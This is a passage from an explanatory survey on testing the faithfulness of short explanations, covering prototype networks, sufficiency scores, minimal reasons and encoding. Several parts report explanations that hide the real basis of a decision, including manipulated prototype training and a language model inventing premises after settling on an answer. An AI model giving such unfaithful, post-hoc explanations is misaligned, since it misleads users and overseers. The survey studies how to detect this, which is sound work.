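| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The usual ten prototypes would be enough for the average decision only on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the guarantee needs about 90% of the prototypes, which is too many for a compact explanation. The averages are not enough to support Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading. Correct decisions on Stanford Cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, but a few decisions that needed very many prototypes could produce that figure even if most needed fewer than ten.

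The figures also depend on the algorithm. The two algorithms can be compared directly on CIFAR-10, because that network's grid has a single cell and each patch-prototype pair therefore corresponds to one prototype. Using the triangle inequality reduced the average from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7. However, readers can't check the resulting guarantee by eye, because it relies on the distances between all the prototypes. On the bird images, which have 49 patches each, correct decisions needed about 671 pairs.

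On every dataset where the sample included wrong decisions, they needed longer lists than correct ones. Many of them were probably close enough that a little unlisted evidence could overturn them. For wrong decisions on the bird dataset, the triangle inequality gave no guarantee until the explanation included all 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long explanation as a sign that the network is unsure. That seems reasonable, although the gap between the two highest class scores might work equally well and takes no extra computation.

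In August 2026, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to ProtoPNet's successors. These are the top-k results for the birds:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Share of its prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | about 16% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 2.3% |

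ProtoPool has far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet because its classes share them, so its 67 prototypes are a much larger share of its total than ProtoPNet's 314 are. TesNet compares vectors by angle instead of distance, and the Gaussian version gives each prototype a spread as well as a position.

PIP-Net's design suits guarantees particularly well because its activations can't exceed 1, its weights are never negative, and most of them are zero. A prototype with zero weight for a rival class can't raise that class's score, so the explanation can often leave it out. But the average of 18 has a standard deviation of 38, so some decisions need far more.

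The ranking varies across datasets. On Oxford Pets, PIP-Net needed 131 prototypes under the top-k algorithm, more than ProtoPNet's 99. An algorithm designed for PIP-Net's sparse weights reduced this to 30. Soria and colleagues also note that they did not prune the networks, a step that removes superfluous prototypes after training and would shorten all the lists.

### Keeping the top ten on real pictures

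One objection to these figures is that a worst-case guarantee is too strict. For photo 1, the counterexample to showing only the royal beak was a picture with a strong royal beak, an equally strong emperor beak and neck patch, and no crests. Few photographs of penguins look like that. The algorithms check every combination of activations within the bounds, including combinations that no picture could produce, so they can return more prototypes than the definition requires.

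In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested networks trained on the birds, using real pictures. They kept only the most active prototypes for each picture and counted how often the decision stayed the same, which measures the shortened network's fidelity to the full one. With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, a successor whose prototypes can change shape, made the same decision for most pictures. ProtoPool did so for only 12% with ten prototypes and 39% with 100 of its 202.

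For ProtoPNet, the ten prototypes shown are often enough to produce the network's answer, even though guaranteeing that answer takes hundreds. But this test is lenient, because dropping a prototype also drops any evidence it gave for a rival class. If the penguin network keeps only the royal beak, photo 1 gets a royal score of 80 and an emperor score of 0. The network still chooses royal by a wide margin, partly because all the evidence for an emperor has been removed. Photo 2 would fail the test, since the shortened network would classify it as a royal penguin. The test reveals the problem only if the test pictures include some like photo 2.

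The ProtoPool results are hard to reconcile. If 67 prototypes are enough on average to guarantee a decision, most decisions should stay the same when only 100 are kept, because a guaranteed decision holds whatever the missing prototypes do. The two teams trained their own networks, and apparently networks of the same design can behave very differently. Users should therefore run the test on their own network. They should also look at each species separately, since one species makes up only about 0.5% of the pictures and barely affects the average.

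Which standard to use depends on what the explanation is for. Someone sorting ordinary bird photos can reasonably use the test with real pictures, while someone who expects unusual or deliberately misleading inputs needs the guarantee. *ProtoAttend* (2019) uses a third, softer measure. Its network decides by weighting training examples, and the measure is how many examples make up 50%, 90% or 95% of the total weight. On MNIST, a standard version needed 365, 1,324 and 1,648 examples. Training the network to concentrate its weights reduced these numbers to a handful, with a small loss of accuracy. Even 95% of the weight doesn't guarantee the decision, because the other 5% could change it in a close case.

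### Whether the match looks like a match

Even a list that guarantees the decision explains little if the reader can't tell what the prototypes mean. "It has a royal beak" is an explanation only if the prototype responds to royal beaks. Soria and colleagues added the names in the penguin example for convenience. A real network provides a photo with a marked region, and the reader has to guess what that region has in common with the matching part of the image being classified.

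*This Looks Like That... Does it?*, by Hoffmann and colleagues, raised this doubt in 2021. According to Schlinge and colleagues, it found that ProtoPNet has trouble with compression artefacts and small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture. They add that Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to draw attention to these problems, not to reject prototype networks.

Davoodi and colleagues later measured how often people see the similarity. They showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of a prototype and the patch that it matched. The workers judged only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar, and 43% of TesNet's, the highest of the seven methods. They accepted 66% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 95% of TesNet's as showing a relevant part of the subject. So a reader will usually understand a TesNet prototype but then fail to see it in the new picture.

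In a further test, participants looked at the top ten prototypes and guessed the network's decision. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet. This is not strong evidence that the explanations work, because Davoodi and colleagues used only pictures for which the decision stayed the same when the network was limited to those ten prototypes. They also gave each prototype's class as a number, next to a confidence score, so participants could find the answer without looking at the pictures, by choosing the class number that came up most often with high confidence. Participants would probably have done nearly as well with just a list of class numbers, which would also explain how people could predict almost every decision when most of the matches made no sense to them.

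Davoodi and colleagues convincingly explain the poor matches. Training rewards the network for telling classes apart, so a patch of a wolf only has to be closer to the wolf prototype than to the fox prototype, and needn't be close to either. When they trained TesNet on seven kinds of cats, dogs and other canines with just one prototype per class, it still reached about 88% accuracy, although the patches hardly looked like the prototypes they matched. Using fewer prototypes makes a network easier to survey as a whole, but it also makes it less likely that any of them resembles a given patch.

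More prototypes don't necessarily mean more distinct reasons. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) cites a finding that more than 200 of ProtoPNet's prototypes are identical or look alike, so a top-ten list could show much the same patch several times. Its successors ProtoPool and ProtoTree have about a tenth as many prototypes, but a single prototype can still represent two things. The paper gives the example of a classifier that detects whether a picture contains "a sun or a dog", which could in theory use one prototype for both.

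### Whether the marked region is the right one

Some of the mismatch may come from how the matches are displayed. The original ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the region that matched a prototype. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the network responded to irrelevant background but the rectangle also included part of the subject, so a reader would naturally assume that the network had responded to the subject. For their own experiments, they outlined only the area where the activation was above 70%.

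The display can also make a network look worse than it is. In *Keep the Faith* (2023), ProtoPNet's display placed almost all the bird prototypes in the background. ProtoPFaith, the paper's more accurate method of tracing a similarity back to the pixels, placed most of them on the bird's body and head. Someone relying on the original display would have wrongly concluded that the network was ignoring the birds.

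Before drawing conclusions from a marked region, it's worth covering it and running the network again. If the similarity hardly changes, the mark is in the wrong place. Covering the rest of the picture instead shows whether the region is enough by itself. Neither result is perfect evidence, because the network can also respond to the grey box used as a cover.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

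Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether good accuracy is evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. They took ProtoViT, a recent prototype network trained on the 200 bird species, replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, retrained it briefly, and measured how well it still recognised birds. They repeated this with patches from photographs of 13 bird species that were not in the dataset.

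| Encoder | Original birds | Other birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The best network lost only 1.5 percentage points, and it did as well with cars as with unfamiliar birds. In another network, a bird's eye matched a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Some matches had an obvious basis, such as blue feathers and blue paintwork, but many had none that a person would recognise.

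This is possible because a prototype is a point in the network's internal space, and the photo only labels it. A patch of a car that happens to lie close to the old prototype can replace it with little loss of accuracy. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the photos are meaningful. A reader's feeling that a match looks right doesn't show this either, because people are good at finding a resemblance once they are told there is one. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias.

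The experiment doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek chose the substitutes on purpose and the smallest network lost almost seven points. The version with other birds is more worrying in practice than the one with cars. Anyone would notice a car in an explanation of a bird, but few readers would realise that the species shown was never among the 200 the network was supposed to recognise. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls the training can make a prototype network's explanation hide the real reason for a decision.

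### Replies from the defenders

Baniecki and Biecek accept that PIP-Net is safe from the substitution of cars for birds, because its training has no step that moves prototypes onto chosen pictures. Davoodi and colleagues recommend looking at all the top prototypes, since others may make sense even when the most active one doesn't. This is sensible advice, although they admit that the most active prototype can also be clear even when the decision is flawed.

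Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler design in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*. They first looked for "ghosted" prototypes, which are never the closest match for any training picture. In a version of ProtoPNet that compares whole pictures, 61% of the prototypes were ghosted on MNIST, 16.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69.5% on CelebA, a dataset of faces. They argue that ghosted prototypes give a false idea of what the model needs, but a ghosted prototype in ProtoPNet can still affect the decision, because the class scores add up all the activations. In photo 1, the yellow crests were only the third most active prototype but still added 30 points to the royal score.

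Their alternative, KMEx, keeps the encoder of an existing network and clusters the training pictures of each class. The cluster centres become the prototypes, and a new picture gets the class of the nearest one. No prototype was ghosted on any of their seven datasets, and accuracy was always within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's (85.3% against 85.6% on CIFAR-10, for example).

With KMEx, a single prototype is a sufficient explanation, because the nearest one determines the class regardless of how far away the others are. This fully solves the problem of the two penguins, but it doesn't help with the problem of the cars, because "nearest" still means nearest in the encoder's space. KMEx is also a new classifier, which can have similar accuracy to the original network and still disagree with it on individual pictures, so anyone who uses KMEx to explain the original should measure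 its fidelity.

### Prototypes in language models

Prototype networks for text have the same structure. A language model turns a text into a vector, the network compares this vector with prototype vectors, and a weighted sum of the similarities gives the class. The user sees training texts that represent the closest prototypes.

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) offered two kinds of evidence in *Proto-lm* that these explanations are faithful. When they removed the prototypes most similar to the input, the model's confidence in its answer fell, and it fell further as they removed more. Removing the least similar prototypes made little difference. They also asked people to reproduce the model's decisions from its top five prototypes. People reproduced 90% of its decisions about the sentiment of film reviews and 92% of those about whether a sentence answers a question, compared with 42% and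 49% when they saw random prototypes.

The first result is good evidence that the closest prototypes matter, but it doesn't show that the five displayed matter most. The second is weaker evidence because people can often judge whether a film review is positive just by reading it, and an accurate model will usually agree with them. LIME, an older method that highlights important words, scored 87% on the film reviews. With 50 reviews and three people per review, that differs from the second result by four answers out of 150.

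Two years later, the same three researchers helped write a critique of their own method, *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It identifies two faults in proto-lm and similar models. First, these models rank prototypes by similarity alone, although the class scores also depend on the weights, so a fairly distant prototype with a large weight can influence the decision more than the closest one. Second, each prototype is a vector that training can place anywhere, but the models display the nearest training text in its place. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between the prototypes and their displayed texts in two models, and it was above zero for every prototype.

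Koulogeorge and colleagues fix the first fault by ranking prototypes by weight times similarity and allowing only positive weights. They fix the second by moving each prototype exactly onto a training text, as ProtoPNet does with pictures. Average accuracy across the tasks rose by 0.7 percentage points for proto-lm and 0.6 for ProtoPatient, but fell by 2.9 for a third model, ProtoTex. They describe the losses as minor. That's fair for most tasks, but the accuracy of one version of ProtoTex fell from 77.6% to 63.1% at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

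The new ranking identifies the main reasons for a decision but can leave out the reasons against it. For photo 1, it would list the royal beak (10 × 8 = 80) and then the yellow crests (15 × 2 = 30). The emperor's neck patch has a weight of 0 for "royal penguin", so it would not be listed, and the reader wouldn't see what limited the evidence for an emperor.

A better list for comparing two classes uses the difference between their weights. The royal beak then counts +80, the crests +30, the neck patch −30, the emperor beak −10 and the black back −2. These add up to 68, the gap between 115 and 47. For photo 2, the same sum is −22, and the two emperor features that caused the change stand out at −70 and −60. With more than two classes, it is natural to compare the winner with the runner-up.

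Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge a limit that ranking cannot remove. The method compares a text with a prototype in the language model's internal space, which does not show why two texts are close together. A film review might match a prototype because both express disappointment or because both are short, and the display would look the same in either case.

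## Checking whether a few input features account for the decision

Anyone who can run the lender's model can test a list of features such as "income, debt, years employed" in two ways. If the list accounts for the decision, removing everything else on the form should barely change the model's output, and removing only those three should change it a lot.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

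Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the standard scores for these two tests. If f is the probability that the model assigns to its original decision on an applicant x, then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the listed features)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the listed features)

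A good list of features has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of approval. The probability falls to 0.86 with only the three listed features, and to 0.35 without them. The list has a sufficiency of 0.04 and a comprehensiveness of 0.55.

Comprehensiveness is related to necessity, but it tests the listed features together. For the applicant with a guarantor, the list "income, debt, years employed" has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible score, because the guarantor still gets her the loan when those features are removed. This combination of scores is a sign that the list leaves out another basis for the decision.

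Scoring a given list takes only two extra runs of the model, but finding the best list can take far more. A form with forty entries has 9,880 possible lists of three and about 138 billion lists of twenty. Hase and colleagues allowed each search method about 1,000 runs per explanation on text datasets. Only their method, which makes small changes to a list and keeps those that improve the score, consistently beat random search, which draws lists at random and keeps the best one. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A bad score may therefore just mean that the search missed a better list.

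### Minimal sufficient reasons

A minimal sufficient reason gives a guarantee instead of a score. As a formula, the guarantee for a set of features S is

f(x's values on S, any values elsewhere) = f(x)

where f is now the decision itself. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual way to find one. The algorithm starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, dropping a feature whenever the others still guarantee the decision. Forty entries require forty checks.

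Each check is slow for a neural network because it has to prove that no values of the dropped features would change the decision. This problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues speed up the check by first attempting the proof on a smaller network with merged neurons, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The table shows how often each method's explanations were sufficient and the average time per image.

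| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 objects | GTSRB traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (sampling) | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS (sampling) | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Proof on the full network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Proof using smaller networks | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Anchors looks for features that nearly always preserve the decision, so the comparison is harsh in counting a single exception as a failure. The proofs also cover only changes of a certain size to each pixel. The explanations are not very compact either. When Bassan and colleagues stopped the faster method after 100 seconds, its explanations of MNIST digits still contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average.

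The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the type of model. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show that checking whether a set of features is sufficient is fast for a single decision tree or linear model but intractable in general for ensembles, which combine several models. The check is already hard for an ensemble of two linear models, but remains manageable for an ensemble of a few decision trees. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still for ensembles, and is NP-complete even for one tree.

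A minimal reason needn't be the smallest one. For the applicant with a guarantor, {income, debt, years employed} is minimal because it is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed, even though {guarantor} alone is also sufficient.

### One decision with two correct explanations

Suppose another lender's model approves an applicant when

income is high AND (there is no debt OR the applicant is in group A)

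One applicant has a high income, no debt, and belongs to group A. The set {income, no debt} is sufficient, because the model would approve her whichever group she belonged to. The set {income, group A} is also sufficient, because the model would approve her even if she had debt. Both sets are minimal, because the model refuses high earners who have debt and are outside group A, and it refuses everyone with a low income.

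The reason the deletion algorithm returns depends on the order in which it checks the features. If it checks group first, it ends with {income, no debt}, and if it checks debt first, it ends with {income, group A}. A provider who would rather not mention group can therefore show only {income, no debt}, and that explanation is still true, minimal and backed by a proof.

The two scores don't reveal the omission either. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, of whom half have high incomes, a tenth have debt and half are in group A, and the three traits are unrelated. Keeping {income, no debt} guarantees approval, so its sufficiency score is a perfect 0. If the tester replaces both features with random values from the other applicants, the model approves her half the time, because someone in group A only needs a high income, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. The set {income, group A} gets the same two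 scores.

Listing all the minimal reasons does reveal the model's reliance on group. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) defines a feature's importance as the share of minimal reasons that contain it. In this example, income gets 1, and debt and group get 0.5 each.

A decision can have a huge number of minimal reasons. If a model approves anyone who passes at least 20 of 40 tests, an applicant who passes all 40 has about 138 billion minimal reasons for approval. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) gives an algorithm that lists minimal reasons until time runs out. At each step it lets some features vary and checks whether the decision can change. If it can't, the features that stayed fixed must contain a reason. In the lending example, once the algorithm has found {income, no debt}, it can let debt vary, confirm that the decision doesn't change,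 and extract {income, group A}.

Many methods don't attempt a full list. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, points out that L2X and INVASE, which train a network to select features, return only one sufficient set per decision. SIS returns several, but only sets that don't overlap, so it would never return both reasons in the lending example, since both contain income. Two recent papers on proof-based explanations, *Slice and Explain* (2026) and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), also warn that a decision may have several sufficient sets. They define sufficiency over a stated range for each feature, and the reader should also check these ranges. If the range for debt only included zero, "income" alone would be a sufficient reason.

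An easier test is to change each applicant's group and run the model again, but the result depends on which applicants the tester uses. Changing group makes no difference for the applicant above or for any of the 900 people without debt, but it reverses the decision for all 50 high earners with debt. Those reversals are only 5% of the 1,000 decisions, which could look like a minor effect, so the tester should report results for applicants with and without debt separately. If the model isn't given group but infers it from an input such as postcode, the tester has to change that input instead.

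### Importance weights

Many explanations give each feature a weight instead of listing reasons. A popular choice is the Shapley value. To compute it, we start from a reference applicant, switch the features to the real applicant's values one by one, and average each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. If the reference applicant has a low income, has debt and is outside group A, the weights in the example are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and group. These weights reveal that the model relies on group, if the lender shows all three.

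But the lender could also choose a reference applicant with a low income and no debt. Income then gets a weight of 1 and group gets 0, because someone without debt gains nothing from being in group A. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most such weights describe associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. They describe causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state.

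In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result about a family of methods that includes Shapley values. For model classes as rich as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as working out how a model behaves near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. For example, to test whether group affects the model's decisions about people with debt, one would change the group value in those people's inputs and rerun the model.

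### Probabilistic sufficient reasons

A full guarantee often requires a long list, because one strange combination of values is enough to break it. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, relax the requirement by asking how often the decision stays the same when the other features vary as they do in the data:

same-decision probability = P(decision on (z, m) = decision on x)

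expected prediction = average of f(z, m)

For each applicant, Wang and colleagues choose a list of at most k features. They average the model's predicted probability of approval over people who share the applicant's values on the listed features, and choose the list with the highest average.

They prefer expected prediction partly because it reflects the model's confidence and can be faster to compute. Computing the same-decision probability exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the data follow naive Bayes, one of the simplest statistical models. Expected prediction is fast to compute for some pairs of model and data distribution, such as decision trees with probabilistic circuits, which are built for such calculations. Sampling is an easy alternative to exact computation. About 1,000 draws estimate the same-decision probability to within three percentage points, although drawing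 realistic values for the missing features can be difficult.

An explanation with a high same-decision probability can still leave out features that change the decision for some people. In the example, the model approves 475 of the 500 high earners, so {income} has a same-decision probability of 0.95. If the lender accepts 95% as sufficient, the explanation becomes "high income", and neither debt nor group appears. But the model refuses the other 25 high earners, all of whom have debt and are outside group A, while approving people in group A with the same income and debt.

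Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, score sufficiency and necessity together. Their explanation is a region of inputs, such as "high income and no debt", and its score for a given output is

P(output | input inside the region) × P(a different output | input outside the region)

The model approves all 450 people in this region and refuses 525 of the 550 outside it. The score is 1 × 525/550, or about 0.95, even though the rule is wrong about every high earner with debt in group A. Chen and colleagues also show that a region can score well by luck when there are few samples. Reports of the score should therefore include the number of samples and a list of the exceptions.

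### Why deleting features can mislead

These tests need the model's output when some features are missing, but most models require a value for every input. If the tester sets debt to 0 to mark it as unknown, the model treats the applicant as debt-free, which counts in her favour. Testers of image models often paint over pixels, and testers of language models replace words with a special marker. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

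Hase and colleagues give the extreme example of a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then tested by replacing the word with the marker. The model never saw the marker in this training, so its output on the marker mostly reflects its starting weights and other settings. Every explanation score compares the model's output on a real word with that arbitrary number.

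Researchers disagree about why this matters. The usual objection, which Hase and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues (2019), is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input was unusual. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, since replacing the features did change the output. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, but the result also depends partly on incidental factors in training. Both concerns are good reasons not to trust a score from a single way of deleting features.

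One remedy is to fill the gaps with values from real data. A lender can take these from its many past applications. Drawing each feature separately can still produce impossible applicants, so it is better to draw several together from people similar to the applicant. But rare combinations will hardly ever appear. If the lender has almost no high earners with debt on file, this test will make that group seem unimportant. Proofs of sufficiency have the opposite problem, because they also cover combinations that never occur.

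For text, filling the gaps works less well. Hase and colleagues removed random words in several ways and measured how much accuracy fell, as a rough guide to how strange the new inputs were. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model regularly reduced accuracy by over 10 percentage points more than the best method did. The best methods were replacing the words with the special marker and blocking the network's attention to them.

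Retraining is another option. ROAR, a method from Hooker and colleagues, removes the supposedly important features from all the examples, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new model has been trained on the altered inputs, but it isn't the model that made the decisions. ROAR also evaluates a large set of explanations at once, so it can't check the explanation that one applicant received.

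Hase and colleagues instead train the original model on both complete inputs and copies with most of the words randomly removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When words were later removed, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models. Their comprehensiveness scores were also up to 24 points lower with random search, which suggests that some high scores on ordinary models arise because the inputs are unlike the training data. This is a good remedy for developers, but it doesn't help someone examining a model that is already making decisions.

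A tester can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate evaluator on random subsets of the features, so that incomplete inputs resemble the evaluator's training data. Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator may use features differently from the original model. Training it to predict the model's decisions instead of the true labels makes the test more relevant to the model's behaviour, but the tester should still measure how often the evaluator and the model agree on complete inputs.

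### Selections that encode the answer

A separate evaluator also helps when the choice of features gives away the answer. Suppose half the pictures in a set belong to class 0 and half to class 1. An explainer takes each whole picture as input and selects one pixel, the leftmost for class 0 and the rightmost for class 1. Both pixels are black in every picture, so neither is informative. A predictor trained on these selections will still score 100%, because it can learn that left means 0 and right means 1. If an evaluator is trained on random selections instead, each pixel appears equally often with both classes, so the evaluator scores 50%, the same as chance.

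L2X and INVASE train one network to select features and another to predict the answer from them, so the first network can learn to signal the answer through its choice of features. Camburu described this risk in 2020 with a hypothetical model that selects only "very" from "very good" and only "not" from "not good". The word "good" affects the prediction in both cases but never appears in the explanation.

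Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proposed a test called EVAL-X. They hide each feature with a probability of one half, regardless of the input, and train an evaluator to maximise

average of log q(y | x with random features hidden)

where q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label y. They then give it the explainer's selections. They also built their own explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor learns only from random selections and so can't learn a code. BASE-X is a version of it that trains both networks together, for comparison. The table shows accuracy on MNIST, where a model that saw the whole picture reached 97.8%.

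| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per digit, and the evaluator's accuracy of 11.4% is hardly better than guessing among ten digits. This is very strong evidence that the predictor was relying on the pixel's position. A smaller gap between the predictor's accuracy and the evaluator's would be harder to interpret, because the evaluator has to handle every possible subset of features and may do poorly on some. This is less of a worry because Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with models trained separately on each subset and got similar results.

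When the test was repeated on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time. Their rankings are evidence that REAL-X's selections contain enough for a doctor to make the diagnosis, but they don't show that the network used the selected features as a doctor would.

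Jethani and colleagues also found that some explainers often omit features that determine which other features matter. In three artificial datasets, one feature set which of two formulas produced the label, so it was important in every case. REAL-X always selected this feature, while the other explainers selected it 24% to 62% of the time.

Group membership plays this role in the lending example. Suppose the provider shows "income" to everyone in group A and "income, debt" to everyone else. A predictor trained on these lists can reproduce every decision because the length of the list reveals the applicant's group, even though no applicant sees the word "group".

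Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this idea into a formal definition. An explanation encodes when, for some of the selections it makes,

P(y | the values shown, and that the explainer chose these features) ≠ P(y | the values shown)

A high income by itself gives a 0.95 probability of approval. If the reader also knows that the provider chose to show only income, the probability rises to 1, so the provider's explanations encode information about the decision in the choice of feature.

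Puli and colleagues used the definition to check the earlier tests. ROAR can give its best possible score to an explanation that encodes. With EVAL-X, the highest-scoring explanation never encodes, but a lower-scoring one that encodes can still beat one that doesn't. They showed this with pictures made of four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal patches set the label. An encoding explanation that showed only the relevant animal patch, and not the colour, scored −0.41, while a non-encoding one that always showed the same animal patch scored −0.61 (higher is better).

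Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of features adds. With this penalty, the score of the encoding explanation fell to −0.87, below that of the one that did not encode. This ranking is guaranteed only with exact probabilities and a large enough penalty, but in practice trained networks estimate the probabilities. They also found encoding when the language model Llama 3 picked out the important words in film reviews.

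REAL-X also produced an encoding explanation when Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, making the same choices as the known encoding explanation across the whole dataset. Explaining these pictures without encoding takes two patches, one for the colour and one for the animal, which the limit ruled out. Making an explanation shorter can therefore cause encoding, even with a method designed to prevent it.

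A list of features can be incomplete even if it doesn't encode the decision. If the lender shows "income, debt" to everyone, the list can't encode anything because it never changes. It fails only for high earners with debt, whose decisions depend on a feature it leaves out. To detect this, the tester has to check how well the list predicts decisions for that group.

### Short explanations of models with many features

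An explanation that gives three features for a decision can be honest even if the model uses forty. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, use the example of someone refused a large loan for having no credit history. If the lack of history outweighs everything in the applicant's favour, that one feature explains the refusal, however many the model uses for other people.

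Their measure, the sparse explanation value (SEV), compares an applicant with a reference, such as someone with typical values for the population. It comes in two versions:

SEV− = the fewest features that must change to the reference values to reverse the decision

SEV+ = the fewest of the applicant's values that, given to the reference person, produce the applicant's decision

In one example, the applicant rents a home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference person has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. The model rates the applicant as high-risk and the reference person as low-risk. SEV+ is 1 because the larger loan alone would make the reference person high-risk. SEV− is 2 because the applicant would need both a smaller loan and either a mortgage or a bachelor's degree to be rated low-risk.

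Sun and colleagues found that most trained classifiers had an average SEV below about 3 on real data, and that further training could reduce it without losing accuracy. This is good evidence that short explanations of single decisions are often possible. But SEV+ shows sufficiency only against one reference person, which is much weaker than a guarantee for all possible values of the other features. The short lists may also differ between applicants, so together they can still involve all forty features. Someone examining the whole model should count how often each feature appears in the lists, separately for each group.

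Sun and colleagues also offer a restricted version that leaves out chosen features, such as age, because an applicant can't change them. In the earlier example, a high earner who has debt and is outside group A is refused, but would be approved if either debt or group changed. If the lender excludes group from its explanations, the applicant sees only "debt". That is useful advice for the applicant, but someone checking for discrimination needs the version with nothing excluded.

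### Choosing and reporting the size

A list with a fixed number of features is easy to read but fits some decisions badly. Camburu criticises L2X for this, since a list of five may leave out an essential feature for one applicant and include unimportant ones for another. Hase and colleagues average their scores over several sizes instead of choosing one. For sufficiency, they keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The average is useful for comparing methods, but a reader who sees only the shortest list needs the score for that list.

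Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection of features that kept accuracy within 5% of a model with all the features. This is reasonable for comparing explainers, but a selection can stay within that limit and still be wrong about a whole group. In the lending example, this rule would select income alone, as the 95% standard did.

It is better to choose the list's size separately for each decision, adding features until the list meets a stated standard of sufficiency. The provider should report that standard and the spread of sizes across applicants, because some decisions may need twenty features even when the average is three. The tester can then plot both scores against size for each group. If one group needs much longer lists than the others, a common limit on size will give that group the least faithful explanations.

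The size of a sufficient reason means little unless readers know how it was found, so a report should state how the provider replaced missing features, which reference it used, which features it excluded and how long it searched. The report should also state whether the provider looked for other minimal reasons. If the search stopped at the first one, the provider should call the result "one sufficient reason", since "the reason" would imply that there were no others.

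## Testing the few factors a language model names for its own decision

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a language model that reads each application, approves or refuses it, and names the three factors that influenced it most. For one refused applicant, the list is "income, debt, years employed". The language model writes this list by predicting text, so the list may not match what led to the refusal. It could write an equally sensible list for another lender's decision. The list is therefore a claim about the model that anyone able to query it can test.

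*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides direct evidence that a model can settle on an answer before it writes its reasons. The researchers predicted a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards a different answer, the model changed its answer and sometimes invented premises to support the new one.

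Even an accurate list wouldn't prove that the model had observed its own decision process. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) compared the weights GPT-4o reported for different attributes with the weights estimated from its choices. The correlation was 0.46 and rose to 0.71 after training on examples of accurate reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that such training may only teach a model facts about its preferences, which it then recalls. Whether the model recalls or observes its preferences matters little to a loan officer, who only needs the list to be accurate.

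### Changing one factor and keeping one factor

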